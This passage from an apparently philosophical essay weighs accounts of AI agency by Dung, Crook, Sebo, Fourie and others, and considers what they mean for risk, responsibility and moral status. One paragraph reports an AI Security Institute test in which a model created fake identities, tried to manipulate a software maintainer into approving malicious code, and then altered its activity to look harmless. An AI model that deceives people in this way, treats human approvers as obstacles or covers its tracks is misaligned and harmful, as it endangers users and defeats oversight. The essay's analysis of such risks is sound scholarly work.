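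Dung's threshold is a bottom-up criterion, so it has the same difficulties as other definitions based on goal-directed behaviour. It excludes the marble only because ascribing a goal to it isn't useful, and the thermostat is still a borderline case.

The choice between the two routes also arises within the dimensions of agency. For example, Butlin and Dung disagree about whether acting for reasons requires reflection. A philosopher who holds a transformative view will doubt that a cat and a human belong on one scale of goal-directedness, because she thinks the capacity to reason changes what wanting is. Dung says his dimensions beyond the threshold are conceptually independent, which is easier to accept on an additive view.

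Dung's scheme has no separate dimension for the biological account. He holds that an account of agency should apply to systems of any origin or material, and he assumes that artificial agents are possible, partly because an account that ruled them out couldn't describe how they differ from one another. That is a good reason if the aim is to describe those differences, but it won't persuade Barandiaran and colleagues. They can accept all five scores for a coding agent and point out that none of them measures whether success matters to the agent. Someone could add a sixth dimension for this, and Crook partly covers it by including self-maintenance under embodiment.

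So describing agency as a profile mostly postpones the choice between starting from human agency and starting from simple behaviour. It is still useful, because two people can agree on everything the coding agent can do and see that they disagree only about which of those abilities count as agency. Whether that disagreement matters depends on what they want to use the word for.

### Assessing risk

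For four of his dimensions, Dung explains how a low score might limit the danger that an AI system would seize power. A system without goals wouldn't seek power systematically. If a system depends on prompts, people can stop prompting it, and if it needs people to affect the world, they can stop helping. A system that can't plan far ahead is unlikely to accumulate much power. He finds the effect of intentionality unclear, since reflecting on its goals might make a system less predictable or might make it less inclined to seek power.

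*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts an incident that shows why low efficacy is a limited safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in a cyber-security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. A human had to approve the code, but the model treated that person as an obstacle to get past. Dung himself warns that a system without efficacy might cause great harm by deceiving people.

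A safety team can learn a lot from this incident without deciding whether the model had beliefs or whether anything mattered to it. The team needs to know how persistently the model pursues a goal and how good it is at getting round obstacles. Both matter, since a thermostat is extremely persistent but can do little harm because it can only switch a heater on and off. The danger is the same even though somebody else assigned the model's goal.

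A system can cause harm without agency, as when a faulty calculator doubles every drug dose and kills people. But once a nurse notices the fault, she can correct for it by halving each dose, whereas a system that pursues a goal may find another way to reach it when somebody blocks the first. This is a good reason for risk assessors to keep a notion of agency, and for this purpose agency need only mean goal-directed behaviour.

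A system can be goal-directed without looking like an agent. Crook discusses a video recommender that its developers trained to maximise watch time. It scores high on goal-directedness and fairly well on learning, but it has no real body and acts only when a user opens the site. Crook argues that people recognise agents largely by their bodies and self-started movement, while learning and flexibility help make an agent hard to deal with. A user may therefore not notice that the recommender is working against her.

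Crook calls such a system adversarial if it behaves as if maximising a quantity that depends on the user acting against her own higher-order goals. These are the goals she chooses on reflection, such as finishing a degree. To a first approximation, what she does is contrary to a goal if

P(goal | what she did) < P(goal | a reasonable alternative)

If a student has an 80% chance of finishing her essay on time if she closes the site now, but only 40% if she watches two more hours of videos, those two hours are contrary to her goal. This is true even if the program doesn't represent the essay or her wish to finish it.

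### Holding someone responsible

A dog can pursue goals persistently, and sometimes dangerously, but we don't hold it morally responsible for what it does. Responsibility seems to require sensitivity to reasons, including reasons unrelated to the task at hand. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives an influential account, on which the process that leads to an action must be the agent's own. Through that process, the agent must recognise reasons, some of them moral, in an intelligible pattern, and must in at least some circumstances act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

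An engineer could test part of this condition in a coding agent that is about to delete old records. She can tell it that the tests need the records, that the law requires the company to keep them, or that a former patient needs them to get treatment. If it stops only in the first case, it responds to reasons about its task but not to legal or moral ones. If it stops in all three but goes ahead when she gives it a silly reason to stop, it meets more of the condition than a dog does. This wouldn't show that the process was the agent's own in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, which involves taking responsibility for it.

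Blame also has a social side. According to Facal's report of the Montreal symposium, Alexis Morin-Martel drew on P. F. Strawson's distinction between two attitudes to other people. In the participant stance, we treat someone as answerable and expect explanations and apologies. In the objective stance, we treat them as something to manage. A chatbot can apologise, but if it retains nothing between conversations, the apology can't affect how it behaves in later ones. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) examines what an artificial agent would need in order to give accounts, demand them from others and use the process to improve, and memory is plausibly part of the answer.

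In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) contrasts a "mechanistic" view of agency, which AI researchers commonly assume, with a "volitional" one, on which AI is not an ethical agent. Dai concludes that where behaviour matters ethically, we should view AI as the outcome of political processes. On that approach, the people to question are still those who chose how to build and use the system.

Fourie objects that a profile shows how much of each capacity a system has but not which type of agency is in question. He distinguishes moral from legal agency, individual from collective, and human from non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation is a collective, non-human legal agent because it can make contracts and be sued, though philosophers still dispute whether it is a moral agent. Legal agency also differs from legal personhood, since a newborn can have rights but can't sign a contract.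 Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the conditions for moral agency, but the law can require less, so it could in principle treat one as a legal agent anyway.

Chai and Railton also use corporations as a model. Courts can fine a company or break it up even though it has no unified mind and no moral emotions. In their view, it is enough that an agent can pursue goals, follow or violate norms, and be benefited or harmed in ways that work as incentives. The last condition is difficult for AI to meet. A fine works because the company has money and its managers want to keep it. A coding agent owns nothing, and deleting it would deter other systems only if their behaviour depended on avoiding deletion. Developers should be wary of building in that disposition.

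### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Moral status is separate from responsibility. A baby has moral status but isn't responsible for anything, while many people hold companies responsible without thinking that companies matter for their own sake.

Facal summarises a talk in Montreal in which the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguishes three levels of agency. Minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that an agent can represent the world and pursue the outcomes it prefers. Rational agency, which Sebo associates mainly with adult humans, adds reflection and the capacity to revise beliefs and desires in light of reasons. He thinks that minimal agency applies to many living things and that the two higher levels are more relevant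 to moral status and responsibility. He recommends asking which capacities matter for a particular moral question rather than whether an AI system is "really" an agent.

Sebo's levels fit animals well, but each level includes those below it, and an AI system may have part of a higher level without all of a lower one. A chatbot can revise an argument when a user points out a mistake, which looks like part of rational agency, although it has little of the autonomy that Sebo requires for the minimal level. A profile can record this combination, but Sebo's levels are easier to apply to moral questions because there are only three.

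Dung reports that, on the dominant view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. If so, even a perfect score on all five of his dimensions wouldn't establish moral status, since none of them requires experience. Some philosophers now think that a form of agency could be sufficient without sentience. Dung doesn't take a side, but he considers what each dimension might contribute. Minimal goal-directedness is necessary for having interests based on agency, but it isn't sufficient. If it were, a thermostat set to 20 degrees might have an interest in keeping that temperature. Destroying a system may be worse if it has long-term plans, because those plans would fail, but only if its interests matter morally.

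That leaves reflection. Someone who considers what she wants and endorses it thereby cares about getting it, and Dung suggests that this might be what makes an interest matter morally. This is worth taking seriously as a sufficient condition, but it can't be a necessary one, because a baby in pain plainly matters and endorses nothing. Anyone who defends the view must therefore accept at least two sources of moral status and explain why endorsement without conscious experience should be one of them. A language model's statement "this is what I care about" is weak evidence of endorsement, for the same reason that its fluent conversation is weak evidence of belief.

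The bottom-up notion of agency that works well for risk is too weak for moral status, because it covers thermostats. The standard theory's notion of an agent with beliefs and desires is closer to what we need, though it may still leave out whatever makes a desire matter to the one who has it.

### The relational objection

All these proposals treat agency as something a system has. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is instead a status people attribute to one another in particular situations, and that it is inseparable from holding one another accountable. They criticise Chan and colleagues for writing of "increasing agency", as though agency were a quantity inside a model. In one study they cite, some people who talked with a chatbot found it agent-like and others didn't. Timaite and Castelle want researchers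 to study when people start to treat a system as an agent, and they support the idea that a system becomes an agent by "social licence".

They also warn that the usual way of talking could lead the public to believe a model acts by itself, which may make it easier for its developer to blame the model when something goes wrong.

The danger is real, but it doesn't mean that models have no agency. A dog acts by itself when it bites a postman, and its owner is still responsible. If anything, a company that sells a system that pursues goals by itself is more responsible than one that sells a hammer, because it knew the system would do things nobody had specifically asked for.

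Attributions of agency can also be wrong. Morin-Martel worries that as AI systems become more convincing, people will begin to suspect that the humans they talk to online aren't genuine agents. Suppose a customer mistakes a woman on a helpline for a bot and stops treating her as answerable. She can still act. If agency consisted only in how others treat someone, it would be hard to say what the customer had got wrong. Timaite and Castelle could reply that other people, such as her colleagues, still treat her as an agent, but that reply wouldn't cover a hermit whom everyone has forgotten, who still acts when he lights a fire.

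Most users don't regard Crook's recommender as an agent, yet it may work against their goals. Timaite and Castelle could call this an effect of the program and reserve the word "agency" for accountability. The disagreement would then be partly about terminology, but a safety team would still need a term for what the recommender has in common with a coding agent.

The relational view is more convincing for other parts of a profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy level depends on how much oversight a person keeps, and legal agency exists only because a legal system grants it. The system's own capacities still matter, though. *Designing for Accountable Agents* treats accountability as a relationship between agents and examines what an individual agent must be able to do to take part in one. A regulator could grant or withdraw a coding agent's licence without any change to its code, but before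 deciding she would want to know what the agent does when somebody blocks its goal.
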